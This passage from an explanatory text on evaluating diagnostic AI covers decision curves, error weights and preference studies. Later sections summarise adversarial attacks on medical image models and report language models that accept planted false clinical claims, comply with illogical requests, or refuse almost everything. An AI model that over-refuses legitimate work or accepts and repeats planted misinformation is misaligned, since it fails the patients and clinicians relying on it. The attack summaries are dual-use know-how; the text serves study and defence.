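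Their example was the spread of prostate cancer into the seminal vesicles, two glands beside the prostate. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that a pathologist can confirm the spread only after surgeons have decided whether to remove the glands. Sparing the tips of the glands helps preserve continence, but leaving cancer behind risks a recurrence. The curves showed the range of threshold probabilities over which each model was useful, and which model was best.

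Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a threshold probability.
2. Count as positive every patient whose predicted probability is at or above it.
3. Count the true and false positives and calculate net benefit.
4. Repeat for other threshold probabilities, for other models, and for a policy of treating everyone.

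The researchers evaluated the model on 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy after a blood test, 192 of whom had cancer. Using the model was better than biopsying every man once the threshold probability reached about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody up to about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. Because using the model was better than either alternative throughout that range, a clinic could adopt it without deciding whose threshold was right.

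The method uses the threshold probability both to decide whom to flag and to weight false alarms against missed findings. The two uses are consistent only if a predicted 10% means a 10% chance of disease, which stops being true when the inputs shift. In the worked example, a patient who scores 1.282 has a 1% probability of disease, so using that score as the cutoff treats a missed finding as being as bad as 99 false alarms. A shift in scores changes this ratio without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it. If every score rises by 0.5, the probability at 1.282 drops to 0.28% and the ratio becomes 357 to 1. If every score falls by 0.5, the probability rises to 3.5% and the ratio becomes about 27 to 1.

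### What other summary measures assume

Papers on diagnostic AI report net benefit far less often than measures with no explicit term for harm. Most of those measures still imply a weight for false alarms relative to missed findings. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms count the same as one missed finding under each measure, for a small change in the clean system's threshold.

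| Measure | Clean | All rise | All fall | Two-sided attack | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 99 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 12 |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 61% | No single weight |

The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. One missed finding therefore counts as much as a number of false alarms equal to the number of healthy patients per diseased patient. That number is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 9 at 10%, however harmful the disease is. In the ADNEX data, a missed malignancy would count as much as about one unnecessary operation, whereas the usual threshold implies nine. Researchers still set thresholds this way, as in a Swiss screening study covered later. Balanced accuracy,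 the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks systems the same way. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) also distinguish accuracy, which the Youden index and ROC curves assess, from usefulness, which net benefit assesses.

F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

FN is the number of missed findings. Flagging a few more patients raises F1 only if the share of them with the disease is more than half the current F1. This threshold is 7.6% for the clean system, or 12 false alarms per case found, and 3.4% after the two-sided attack, or 29 false alarms per case found. The attack therefore changes the relative weight of false alarms and missed findings in F1, as well as the errors themselves. F1 also nearly doubles when all scores fall, although the system then misses more than twice as many patients with the disease.

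Sensitivity at a fixed specificity has no single weight, because it ignores false alarms up to the limit and allows none beyond it. If testers reset the threshold each time to reach 90% specificity, neither one-way shift changes the result, though both affect patients whose hospital has not changed its threshold. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum requirements of this kind because even a reasonable-sounding one, such as "at least 90% sensitivity", can require very different threshold probabilities depending on specificity and prevalence.

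*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) is a journal article giving guidance from a group within STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods. It assesses 32 measures against two requirements. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. Second, it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the harms of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements, and F1 was the only one that met neither.

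The ADNEX model shows why the first requirement matters. The women had 23% more malignancies than the model predicted. When the researchers rescaled its probabilities to correct this, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and most of the improper summary measures of classification got markedly worse. A hospital that relied on such measures might have rejected the correction.

For most purposes, the guidance recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot (predicted probabilities against observed rates of disease), net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. It treats sensitivity and specificity as optional. That suits a hospital deciding whether to use a model, but net benefit alone is a poor way to identify what has gone wrong with one. When one missed finding counts as much as 99 false alarms, both one-way shifts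 have a net benefit of 74.5, though one adds 1,160 false alarms and the other adds 12 missed findings.

### The harms on each side

The harm of a false alarm depends on what it leads to. In Aberdeen, senior readers dismissed most of Mia's false alarms within a minute but recalled some women who did not have cancer. C_FP has to average over both groups. Further tests can injure people, and repeated screening makes a false alarm more likely. According to California Healthline's *MAMMOGRAMS*, an older American study estimated that nearly half of women screened annually would have at least one false alarm in ten years, and that almost one in five would have an unnecessary biopsy.

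Evidence is mixed on how long anxiety lasts after a false alarm. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies that together followed 671 women with false-positive mammograms. These women reported worse psychological effects than women with negative results, even three years later. In an American study, the extra anxiety was gone within a year. False alarms also cost money and take up staff time, and patients with real disease may wait longer for the same scanners and specialists.

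Alert fatigue is the tendency of clinicians who see many false alerts to start dismissing alerts, including correct ones, without checking them. As a result, false positives lead to missed findings. The upward shift in the worked example more than doubles the number of flags but identifies only six more cases. If the extra workload led clinicians to dismiss even one flag in 15 unread, that gain would be lost. Net benefit leaves this effect out because it gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are.

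A missed finding delays treatment and can take away the patient's chance of a cure. It may also falsely reassure the patient, who then ignores later symptoms. But missing a cancer does no harm if it would never have made the patient ill. Screening finds some cancers of this kind, and net benefit counts them as true positives even though treating them does only harm.

### How many false alarms people accept

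Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The "enhanced" version found one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but caused more unnecessary colonoscopies. The researchers varied the number of extra false positives between questions, in random order, to find the highest number each participant would accept. They explained that colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 procedures.

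The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false positives to detect one extra cancer. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250, the highest number offered, for patients. For polyps, growths that can become cancerous, the medians were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients. In the cancer questions, more than a third of patients preferred the enhanced scan however many false positives it caused, compared with 6% of professionals.

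Taken literally, the patients' ratio of 4,250 to 1 would make the scan pointless. It sets the threshold probability for a colonoscopy at about 0.02%, but on the study's assumptions, someone with a negative standard scan still has about a 0.03% chance of cancer. The decision rule would therefore recommend a colonoscopy even after a negative scan. The patients probably meant only that finding a cancer matters far more than avoiding a false alarm. About a third of the participants who at first accepted any number of false positives set a limit after seeing slides that stressed the harms.

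*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower ratios from a broader set of questions. Its 1,018 UK participants chose between two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer, or no screening. The options differed in deaths prevented, cancers prevented, overdiagnosis, false positives and false negatives. Dividing the published coefficients shows that one false negative counted as much as about 11 false positives, and one death as much as about 140. Both ratios are approximate because the false-positive coefficient is rounded to 0.002. The false-negative ratio is low partly because participants considered deaths separately.

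Other studies report ratios between these extremes. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants accepted 205 more false positives for each life saved. The paper compares this with 47.8 per breast cancer death avoided in an earlier study, and with an American survey in which 63% of women thought 500 or more per life saved was reasonable and 37% would accept 10,000. In *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, Kerlikowske and Ernster (2000) doubted that the American survey had measured true tolerance, because the survey hadn't described the physical and psychological consequences of a false positive. The criticism is fair, although 39% of the respondents who had experienced a false positive would also accept 10,000.

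These ratios can't simply be averaged, because some are per cancer found and others per death prevented. Across the studies, people considered a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm, but the results don't provide a number that a hospital could enter into the formula.

### One ratio for every patient

A reasonable objection to net benefit is that patients differ too much to share a ratio. A lecturer, as reported in UroToday's *AUA 2017*, suggested accepting four unnecessary biopsies per high-risk prostate cancer found in older men, but 20 in younger, healthier ones. In the lecture's example, biopsying every man with a raised blood test finds 250 high-risk cancers and leads to 750 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying only men who also have a positive second marker finds 225 cancers and leads to 400 unnecessary biopsies.

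At four to one, the ratio for the older men, using the marker is better than biopsying everyone, by 125 to 62.5. At 20 to one, the ratio for the younger men, it is slightly worse, by 205 to 212.5. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* reports a similar trade-off, in which raising the threshold probability from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed six more significant cancers. The paper suggests that a higher threshold may suit patients who especially want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious illnesses.

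Preferences differ even among people with the same risk. In Dennison and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of participants strongly favoured screening, and the model predicted that they would usually choose it even if it had harms and no benefits. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

A decision curve handles much of the disagreement about how to weigh false alarms against missed findings by showing results for a range of ratios. If one system is better throughout the range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. This is true of the two-sided attack in the worked example, which is worse for everybody, but not of the one-way shifts, which would help some patients and harm others. A decision curve also can't help a hospital whose software shows only "flag" or "no flag", because every patient then gets the same threshold, whatever they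 would have chosen.

### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

Boone and Dennison's teams asked about honest mistakes, and their ratios may not apply to errors that someone causes deliberately. A good argument for applying them anyway is that a tumour grows at the same rate whether its image was blurred by accident or altered by an insurer. A hospital that can't tell which inputs somebody has altered also has to set one threshold for all of them, and the ordinary weights seem right for setting it.

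C_FP and C_FN are averages, but an attacker doesn't choose errors at random. Most of Mia's false alarms take a minute of the panel's time, while the dishonest dermatologist described earlier wants only the false alarms that end in surgery. In the worked example, an attack on 1% of healthy patients adds about 89 false positives per 10,000 people screened. If 99 false positives are weighted the same as one missed finding, these do as much harm as 0.9 of a missed finding. If all 89 led to unnecessary operations, and nine such operations were as bad as one missed finding, they would do as much harm as nearly ten missed findings.

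Deliberate errors can also do harm that neither average includes. Patients who learn that somebody altered their scans may stop attending screening, and an attack that benefits the attacker will probably be repeated. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to use ordinary weights to set its threshold and heavier ones to decide how much to spend on preventing manipulation. These preference studies can't establish how much heavier those weights should be.

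## Laboratory attacks on models that read images and signals

In a laboratory attack, researchers alter images whose correct diagnosis they know and count how many of a model's answers change. The result depends partly on how much they let the attacker know. In a full-knowledge, or "white-box", attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate its gradient for any image. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the training data as part of that knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge can submit images and see the output. An attacker with no access has to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the real one.

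All the experiments below are attacks on image models. A heart tracing is also a list of numbers, so an attacker could use the same gradient methods on it, but success rates measured on images may not apply to tracings.

### Erasing and inserting tumours

In a 2021 Pittsburgh study, Zhou and colleagues tested content tampering in mammograms, first on a diagnostic model and then on radiologists. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained the model on images from 80% of the women and kept images from another 10% for the final test. They then trained two image generators, one to remove cancerous tissue and one to insert it. Each generator was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish altered images from genuine ones.

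That second network started as a copy of the diagnostic model, and the generators learned from the same hospital's images, so the attacker had nearly full knowledge. Zhou and colleagues thought an attacker could train such generators on mammograms from elsewhere, but they did not test this.

The table shows what happened at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Cancer images, lesion removed | Cancer-free images, lesion inserted |
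|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 74 | 364 |
| Correct before the change | 44 (59.5%) | 319 (87.6%) |
| Of these, answer reversed | 42 (95.5%) | 209 (65.5%) |
| Of these, answer unchanged | 2 | 110 |

The paper does not report what happened to the 30 cancers that the model had already missed or to its 45 existing false alarms. If the model's outputs for those cases stayed the same, sensitivity fell from 59.5% to 2.7% and specificity from 87.6% to 30.2%. Results were similar at a lower image resolution, where the model missed 38 of the 43 cancers it had previously detected and changed 202 of its 303 correct negatives to positives.

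The AUC on the original images was 0.82. For the altered images, the researchers flipped the labels, so that an image with its tumour erased counted as healthy and an image with an inserted tumour counted as cancer. The AUC against these flipped labels was 0.94. Against the patients' true status, it was 1 − 0.94, or 0.06. If you picked one altered image from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without it, the healthy woman's image would have the higher score 94% of the time.

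Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image beside its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally they judged 440 new images.

| Years in breast imaging | Fakes recognized before training | Fakes recognized after | Real images recognized before | Real images recognized after |
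|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Experience was a poor predictor of performance, and training affected the radiologists differently. After training, the radiologist with 13 years' experience recognized 14 percentage points more of the fake images but 16 points fewer of the real ones, so she had mostly become more suspicious, much as if a model's threshold for calling an image fake had been lowered. The radiologist with 12 years' experience gained 16 points on the fake images and lost only three on the real ones, which looks like learning to tell them apart. The least experienced radiologist called 35% of real images fake after training, but only 27% of fake ones.

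Before the training, four of the five detected a smaller share of the forgeries when a tumour had been erased than when one had been inserted. The differences were mostly small, but they suggest that erasing a tumour is at least as hard to detect as inserting one.

Half the images in the test were fake, a far higher share than any clinic would expect. If one mammogram in 1,000 were fake, the best of the five radiologists, who recognized 71% of fakes and called 6% of real images fake, would wrongly suspect about 84 real mammograms for every fake she caught. The radiologists also saw the images at roughly half their original width and height, so they may have lacked some of the fine detail they normally use.

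### Correct about the image, wrong about the patient

If somebody erases a tumour from an image and the model answers "no cancer", the answer may correctly describe the altered image, but it misses the patient's cancer. Zhou and colleagues therefore count it as a missed finding. The AUC of 0.94 measures how well the model's answers match the altered images, and the AUC of 0.06 measures how well they match the patients' true diagnoses.

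A perfect forgery should score just like a genuine image of the kind it imitates. The Pittsburgh model called 87.6% of genuine cancer-free images negative and 59.5% of genuine cancers positive, so perfect erasures should produce negative answers, and perfect insertions false alarms, at about those rates. The observed rates were 95.5% for erasures and 65.5% for insertions. Most of the gap between the two error rates therefore comes from the model's ordinary operating point. With a lower threshold, it would have flagged more of the inserted tumours and called fewer of the erased ones negative.

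Making a model more accurate therefore does not protect it against tampering, because a model that read every genuine image correctly would also read every perfect forgery as genuine. Some of the 110 insertions that failed in Pittsburgh probably failed only because the model also misses many real tumours.

Both attacks did slightly better than perfect forgeries should. One possible reason is that the researchers counted only images that the model had first read correctly, which may have been easier to alter convincingly. The generators, which learned from a copy of the model, may also have added patterns that the model responds to strongly but a radiologist would not. In that case the attack was partly a perturbation, and the model misread some of the altered images. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis. A radiologist who still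 saw a tumour in an "erased" image would have shown that the model had misread it.

### Perturbed chest X-rays

A perturbed image still shows the disease, so a wrong answer is the model's mistake. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, the May 2026 preprint discussed earlier, reports results separately for each diagnosis. The researchers trained a model on 600 chest X-rays, 200 each of COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 50 of each. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range. Correct answers fell from 100% to 72% on COVID-19 images, from 90% to 70% on other pneumonia and from 78% to 42% on normal lungs.

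Each group had 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points. After the attack, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83% for COVID-19 images and from about 29% to 56% for normal images. Normal images lost eight points more than COVID-19 images did, a difference of only four X-rays. The model was also weak. It reached 100% accuracy on its 600 training images but 89.3% on the test images, so it had probably memorized part of a very small training set.

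Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, had an image generator redraw each X-ray, guided by a short text prompt, instead of adding noise. The attack adjusted the numbers that represent one word of the prompt until the redrawn X-ray changed the diagnostic model's answer, while keeping the picture close to the original. This also required full knowledge of the diagnostic model.

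The paper reports tests of three models on atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and then on 15 chest conditions at once. For atelectasis, the models' AUCs fell from 0.79 to 0.39, from 0.76 to 0.56 and from 0.68 to 0.40. For the 15 conditions, all three fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49. An AUC below 0.5 means that X-rays without the disease tend to score higher than X-rays with it. The paper does not report sensitivity or specificity, so it does not show how a hospital's false alarms and missed findings would change.

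A clinician compared the redrawn X-rays with the originals. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, so for practical purposes the attack on those was a perturbation that preserved the medical content. For the images with several possible diseases, the interpretation stayed the same for only 73.8%. The generator may have altered the medical content in about a quarter of these, and the model's new answer might have been reasonable for the new image. The exact number is hard to determine because clinicians sometimes change their interpretation when they read the same X-ray twice. Pal and colleagues describe the assessment as a first step and want several radiologists to repeat it.

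### How much the attacker has to know

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, compared an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't. Their models classify images of single blood cells as infected with malaria parasites or uninfected, and are meant for portable microscopes in places with few experts. The main model was 97.9% accurate after they compressed it to fit a small device.

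With full knowledge, an attack that adjusted the image in 20 small steps reduced its accuracy to exactly 0%. Guessing would give about 50%. A score of zero means that the model called every infected cell healthy and every healthy cell infected, so sensitivity and specificity were both zero on the attacked images. (The researchers attacked only images that the uncompressed model had first classified correctly.)

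Under a weaker, single-step attack, the compressed model had kept 68% accuracy, compared with 15% for the uncompressed one, so compression seemed to offer some protection. The 20-step attack showed that it offered none. The COVID-19 attack also used a single step, so its results should be read as a lower limit on the possible damage. The 20-step result also raises a doubt about the comparison in Pal and colleagues' study, where an attack of the multi-step type lowered one model's AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745. The noise attacks in that study may have been weaker than they needed to be, which would make the new method look better by comparison.

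Hasan and colleagues simulated an attacker with no access to the main model by calculating the noise on a different model. The main model still classified 81% of the noisy images correctly, although they allowed changes more than three times as large as those that had reduced accuracy to zero. They attribute this to the models' different designs. The substitute was a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbouring regions, and the main model was a transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

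*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. A pathology foundation model is a general-purpose model that turns a tissue image into a list of features that other software uses to make a diagnosis. The researchers created a single noise pattern that an attacker could add to any tissue image. They needed one foundation model, 900 small images and about 13 minutes of computing.

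On new images of nine tissue types, the pattern reduced that model's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, roughly what guessing would achieve. It also worked on six other foundation models that were not used to create it, reducing accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% in one and from 96.4% to 48.7% in another. Two convolutional networks were also vulnerable, and the accuracy of one fell from 92.8% to 46.9% on a different set of images. Differences in model design made the drop smaller in some cases but did not prevent it.

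The likelier explanation is what the noise was designed to do. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to scramble the features, which different models tend to share. When they designed it to change one model's final answer, it transferred less well to other models. Hasan and colleagues used the second kind of noise, so their 81% may be due as much to the attack they chose as to the strength of their model.

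An attack's effect depends on what the attacker knows about the image as well as the model. Wang and colleagues tested three attackers who all had the model. The first also had the exact image and could tailor the noise to it, which reduced accuracy to 0% on the targeted images but left it at 95% on others. The second knew only the type of tissue and reduced accuracy on new images of that type to 29.8%. The third knew nothing about the image and used a fixed pattern. Someone who wants to change one patient's diagnosis and can open that patient's file has the same knowledge of the image as the first attacker.

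In the same study, random noise of the same strength as the attack hardly affected any of the foundation models. This is expected, because random changes largely cancel out, while an attack aligns them to push the score in one direction. The result counts against a claim in the COVID-19 preprint, which suggests that ordinary scanner differences and image compression are as large as its attack and that hospital systems may therefore already be failing in the same way. The size of a change isn't enough to predict its effect. Scanner differences aren't random noise, and they can shift scores a good deal, but an adversarial test doesn't measure by how much.

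An attacker with partial knowledge of a model can work by trial and error. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) changed one pixel in each image, or up to a few in some tests, using only the model's confidence scores to judge which changes helped. Their search tried 100 candidate changes at a time for up to 100 rounds. They concluded that most of the medical images were vulnerable. A hospital system that displays its confidence score would give an attacker this feedback, while one that shows only "flag" or "no flag" would give much less. Several thousand submissions of nearly identical X-rays should also be easy to notice if someone monitors what is submitted.

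### What accuracy hides

Much of this research reports only overall accuracy, or the share of answers that an attack changed. Overall accuracy can mislead when disease is rare. In one of Tsai and colleagues' sets of chest X-rays, a model could reach 94% accuracy by labeling every image normal.

Accuracy may not show which kind of error a model makes, even when the two groups are the same size. The malaria test set was evenly balanced, so the 81% accuracy under the transferred attack was the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model might have missed 38% of infected cells and raised no false alarms, or done the reverse, or anything in between. The two extremes would affect diagnosis very differently because each image shows a cell, not a patient. Most cells in a blood sample are uninfected even when the patient has malaria, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them could make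 nearly every patient look infected. But a patient with many infected cells might still be diagnosed correctly if the model missed a third of them.

Wang and colleagues also report only accuracy. In their test closest to clinical practice, they added a noise pattern to whole-slide images of tumour tissue and asked an AI assistant questions about them. When asked whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors, which doctors use to decide on hormone treatment, the assistant's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. About 19 more patients in every 100 would get a wrong answer, but they do not report how many would miss hormone treatment that could help them and how many would be offered it when it couldn't. The noise is not designed to push the model towards a particular wrong answer, so the design of the attack doesn't indicate which error would be more common.

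*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on software that affects patients less directly. A model observer takes the place of a human reader when a hospital decides how much radiation its CT scanner should use. The one in this study processes scans of a plastic block containing small cylinders, gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present, and marks the position. If the software can still detect the cylinders in scans made with less radiation, the hospital can consider lowering the dose.

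A single-step attack by someone with full knowledge of the model changed up to 75% of the confidence ratings while the alteration remained invisible. A slower method that searches for the smallest effective change altered 52% of the ratings and 55% of the positions. Training the model on attacked images reduced these rates considerably, and a later section covers such defences. However, the success rates treat a change from 3 to 2 the same as a change from 3 to 0, and the paper doesn't separate missed cylinders from falsely reported ones. Software that misses visible cylinders would lead a hospital to use more radiation than it needs, while software that reports cylinders nobody can see would justify scans too poor to show small tumours.

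The attack on positions also reveals an error that sensitivity does not measure. If a breast-screening system flags a woman with cancer but outlines the wrong part of the image, the result still counts as a true positive. The senior readers may dismiss the flag if they look at the outlined area and find nothing.

### Which error rises more

Only three of these studies report enough to compare the two errors, and they disagree.

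| Experiment | Correct answers lost on diseased images | Correct answers lost on healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, tumours erased or inserted | 42 of 44 (95%) | 209 of 319 (66%) |
| *Adversarial Fragility*, COVID-19 and normal X-rays | 14 of 50 (28%) | 18 of 39 (46%) |
| Hasan and colleagues, malaria, full knowledge | All | All |

The position of the threshold explains the Pittsburgh result fairly well, as the comparison with perfect forgeries showed. It may also explain why the chest X-rays showed the opposite pattern. Before the attack, the X-ray model had misclassified 22% of normal images and none of the COVID-19 ones, so the normal images were probably closer to the decision boundary and easier to push across it. The difference between 28% and 46% could still be due to chance. In the malaria experiment, the attack was strong enough to push every image across the boundary,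 so the boundary's position made no difference.

Class balance is a less convincing explanation. The mix of diseased and healthy images in a test doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, though it does affect any figure that pools them. Zhou and colleagues found that 69.1% of the altered images changed the model's answer. This pooled figure is close to the rate for insertions because 319 of the 363 images were cancer-free. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise it to 80.5%. The mix of images in training could matter more, since it can affect how readily a model flags disease. Two-thirds of the chest X-rays used for training showed some illness, which might have made false alarms easier to cause. But none of the three studies varied only the training mix, so this remains a guess.

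The attack's goal matters too. The attack on the COVID-19 model was designed to produce any wrong answer. For COVID-19 and normal images, most of the wrong answers were "other pneumonia", which can count as a missed finding or a false alarm depending on the model's job, as explained earlier. In their test of 15 conditions, Pal and colleagues instead aimed for missed findings and counted an attack as successful only if the model missed every disease present. Their criterion could not register false alarms, but their printed examples include three normal X-rays on which the model reported a disease after the attack.

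Taken together, these results don't support a general rule that attacks cause more of one error than the other.

### Getting altered images into a hospital

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could get an altered image into a working hospital system. Wang and colleagues list possible entry points, including the network between the slide scanner and the archive, and the websites where patients upload slides for a second opinion. They also suggest someone could build a noise pattern into glass slides or cover slips during manufacture. Their experiments added the pattern digitally, so it is unknown whether a physical version would still work when imaged through a microscope.

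Results from attacks that assume full knowledge of the model are most relevant to insiders and to products built on models that anyone can download. The dishonest dermatologist described earlier has every patient's images but probably not the insurer's model, and would have to rely on transfer or trial and error. An insurer that receives the images and runs its own model has both.

None of these studies attacked a commercial diagnostic product. Wang and colleagues argue that even proprietary, regulated systems are at risk because their noise worked on models that had not been used to create it. That is plausible for a product built on one of the public foundation models they tested, but a company may use different training data, preprocess images differently, or set another threshold. Better accuracy on ordinary images would make a product more likely to accept a convincing forgery. It is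 also a poor guide to how a product handles perturbations, since they cut the malaria model's accuracy from 97.9% to zero.

The experiments also do not measure how often attacks occur, because the researchers chose which images to alter. The success rates apply only to attempted attacks, and rare attacks would barely change a hospital's overall sensitivity even if they always succeeded.

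## Laboratory tests of language models with misleading clinical input

To change an image model's answer, an attacker usually needs software to work out which pixels to alter. A language model takes ordinary text as input, so anyone who can write in a patient's notes can try to change its answer. A relative who offers reassurance may also change it without meaning to.

### Operating points for answers in words

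To find the operating point of a model that answers in sentences, testers give it many cases with known correct answers and sort each reply into a category, such as "emergency" or "not an emergency". They can then calculate sensitivity and specificity, treating emergencies as the positive cases. If the model can also answer "unsure", testers need its abstention rate too, preferably for each patient group.

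Scoring free-text triage advice requires judgment, for example about whether "try to be seen today, and go to hospital if it gets worse" counts as emergency advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used two other language models to sort 850 free-text replies into four levels of urgency. They agreed on 94.7% of the replies, so the category of the other 45 or so depends on which model sorts them. Both models may also have made the same mistake on replies where they agreed.

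An abstention such as "unsure" works much like a flag if it sends the case to a doctor, but it can do as much harm as a missed finding if a patient at home reads it and does nothing.

### Readiness and ability

Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer who misses a faint signal because they can't tell it from background noise and one who can but wants stronger evidence before reporting it. Applied to a language model, the theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence and that the model answers "urgent" when the evidence passes a cutoff. The earlier worked example had the same structure, but here both the evidence and the cutoff are hidden.

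Let z(x) be the inverse of Φ, the value below which a share x of the standard normal distribution lies. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, then:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = (z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)) ÷ 2

The first number, d′, measures how well the model separates emergencies from non-urgent cases, as the distance between the two groups' means in standard deviations. The second, c, is positive when the model is biased toward answering "non-urgent" and negative when it is biased toward "urgent". The table uses invented results for 100 emergencies and 100 non-urgent cases.

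| Input | Emergencies called urgent | Non-urgent cases called urgent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Reassuring remark added | 78 | 4 | 2.52 | 0.49 |
| Important details garbled | 78 | 22 | 1.54 | 0 |

The reassuring remark and the garbled details each cause 12 more missed emergencies. Like a new threshold for an image model, an instruction to treat doubtful cases as urgent might undo most of the harm from the remark, but it can't replace the information lost when details are garbled. A tester who used only emergencies could not tell the two problems apart, and several of the best-known studies used only one kind of case.

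Testers can't tell from a single pair of rates whether the theory's assumptions hold for a particular model. They could check by repeating the cases under more and less cautious instructions and plotting the results, which would also give them a rough ROC curve.

There is some evidence that language models can have the ability to object to a flawed request but too little readiness to use it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw.

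Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a September 2026 paper in which researchers gave 20 models unsafe clinical instructions. Brief reminders to check or escalate such requests cut the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The article doesn't report how often the reminders made models question sound instructions, so the models may have become better at telling unsafe instructions from sound ones, or just more cautious about all instructions.

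### Fabricated advice in hospital notes

In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a study of false medical claims in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts the study's size at nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* puts it at 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

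The researchers used three kinds of text: real discharge notes, health myths collected from Reddit, and 300 short cases they invented. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each discharge note, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, the basic prompt asked each model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information.

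Dennstädt reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Across all the material, they accepted roughly 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

If the task is to detect false claims, these are miss rates, and the models' sensitivity was 53.9% for discharge notes and 91.1% for Reddit. Specificity would be the share of true claims that the models did not reject, but none of these accounts describes a matching set of true claims. A model that rejected everything on Reddit would have scored perfectly on that part of the test. The gap between the 46% and 9% miss rates could therefore come from a greater tendency to reject claims from social media, a better ability to recognize the myths found there, or both.

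The false claims also differed between the two sources. The Reddit myths were already public, so the models may have seen rebuttals in training. Doctors invented the false advice in the discharge notes specifically for the study, and some of it was only subtly wrong, such as an instruction to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to put the same claim in both a Reddit post and a discharge note.

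Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The better evidence for this comes from tests that varied the prompt but not the claim. Adding that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim made models accept it more often. Adding that many people supported it reduced acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth, perhaps because the models treated the weak argument as a sign that the claim might be false.

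GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. It would appear to be the safest model in the study if its abstention rate were not reported.

In an earlier Mount Sinai study, six models without safeguards repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs in up to 83% of simulated cases (Medical Economics, 2025). Cautionary prompts reduced the rate but did not eliminate the problem. Repeating an invented laboratory value is closer to a diagnostic error than giving bad advice about milk, because clinicians base diagnoses on such values.

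### Hidden instructions

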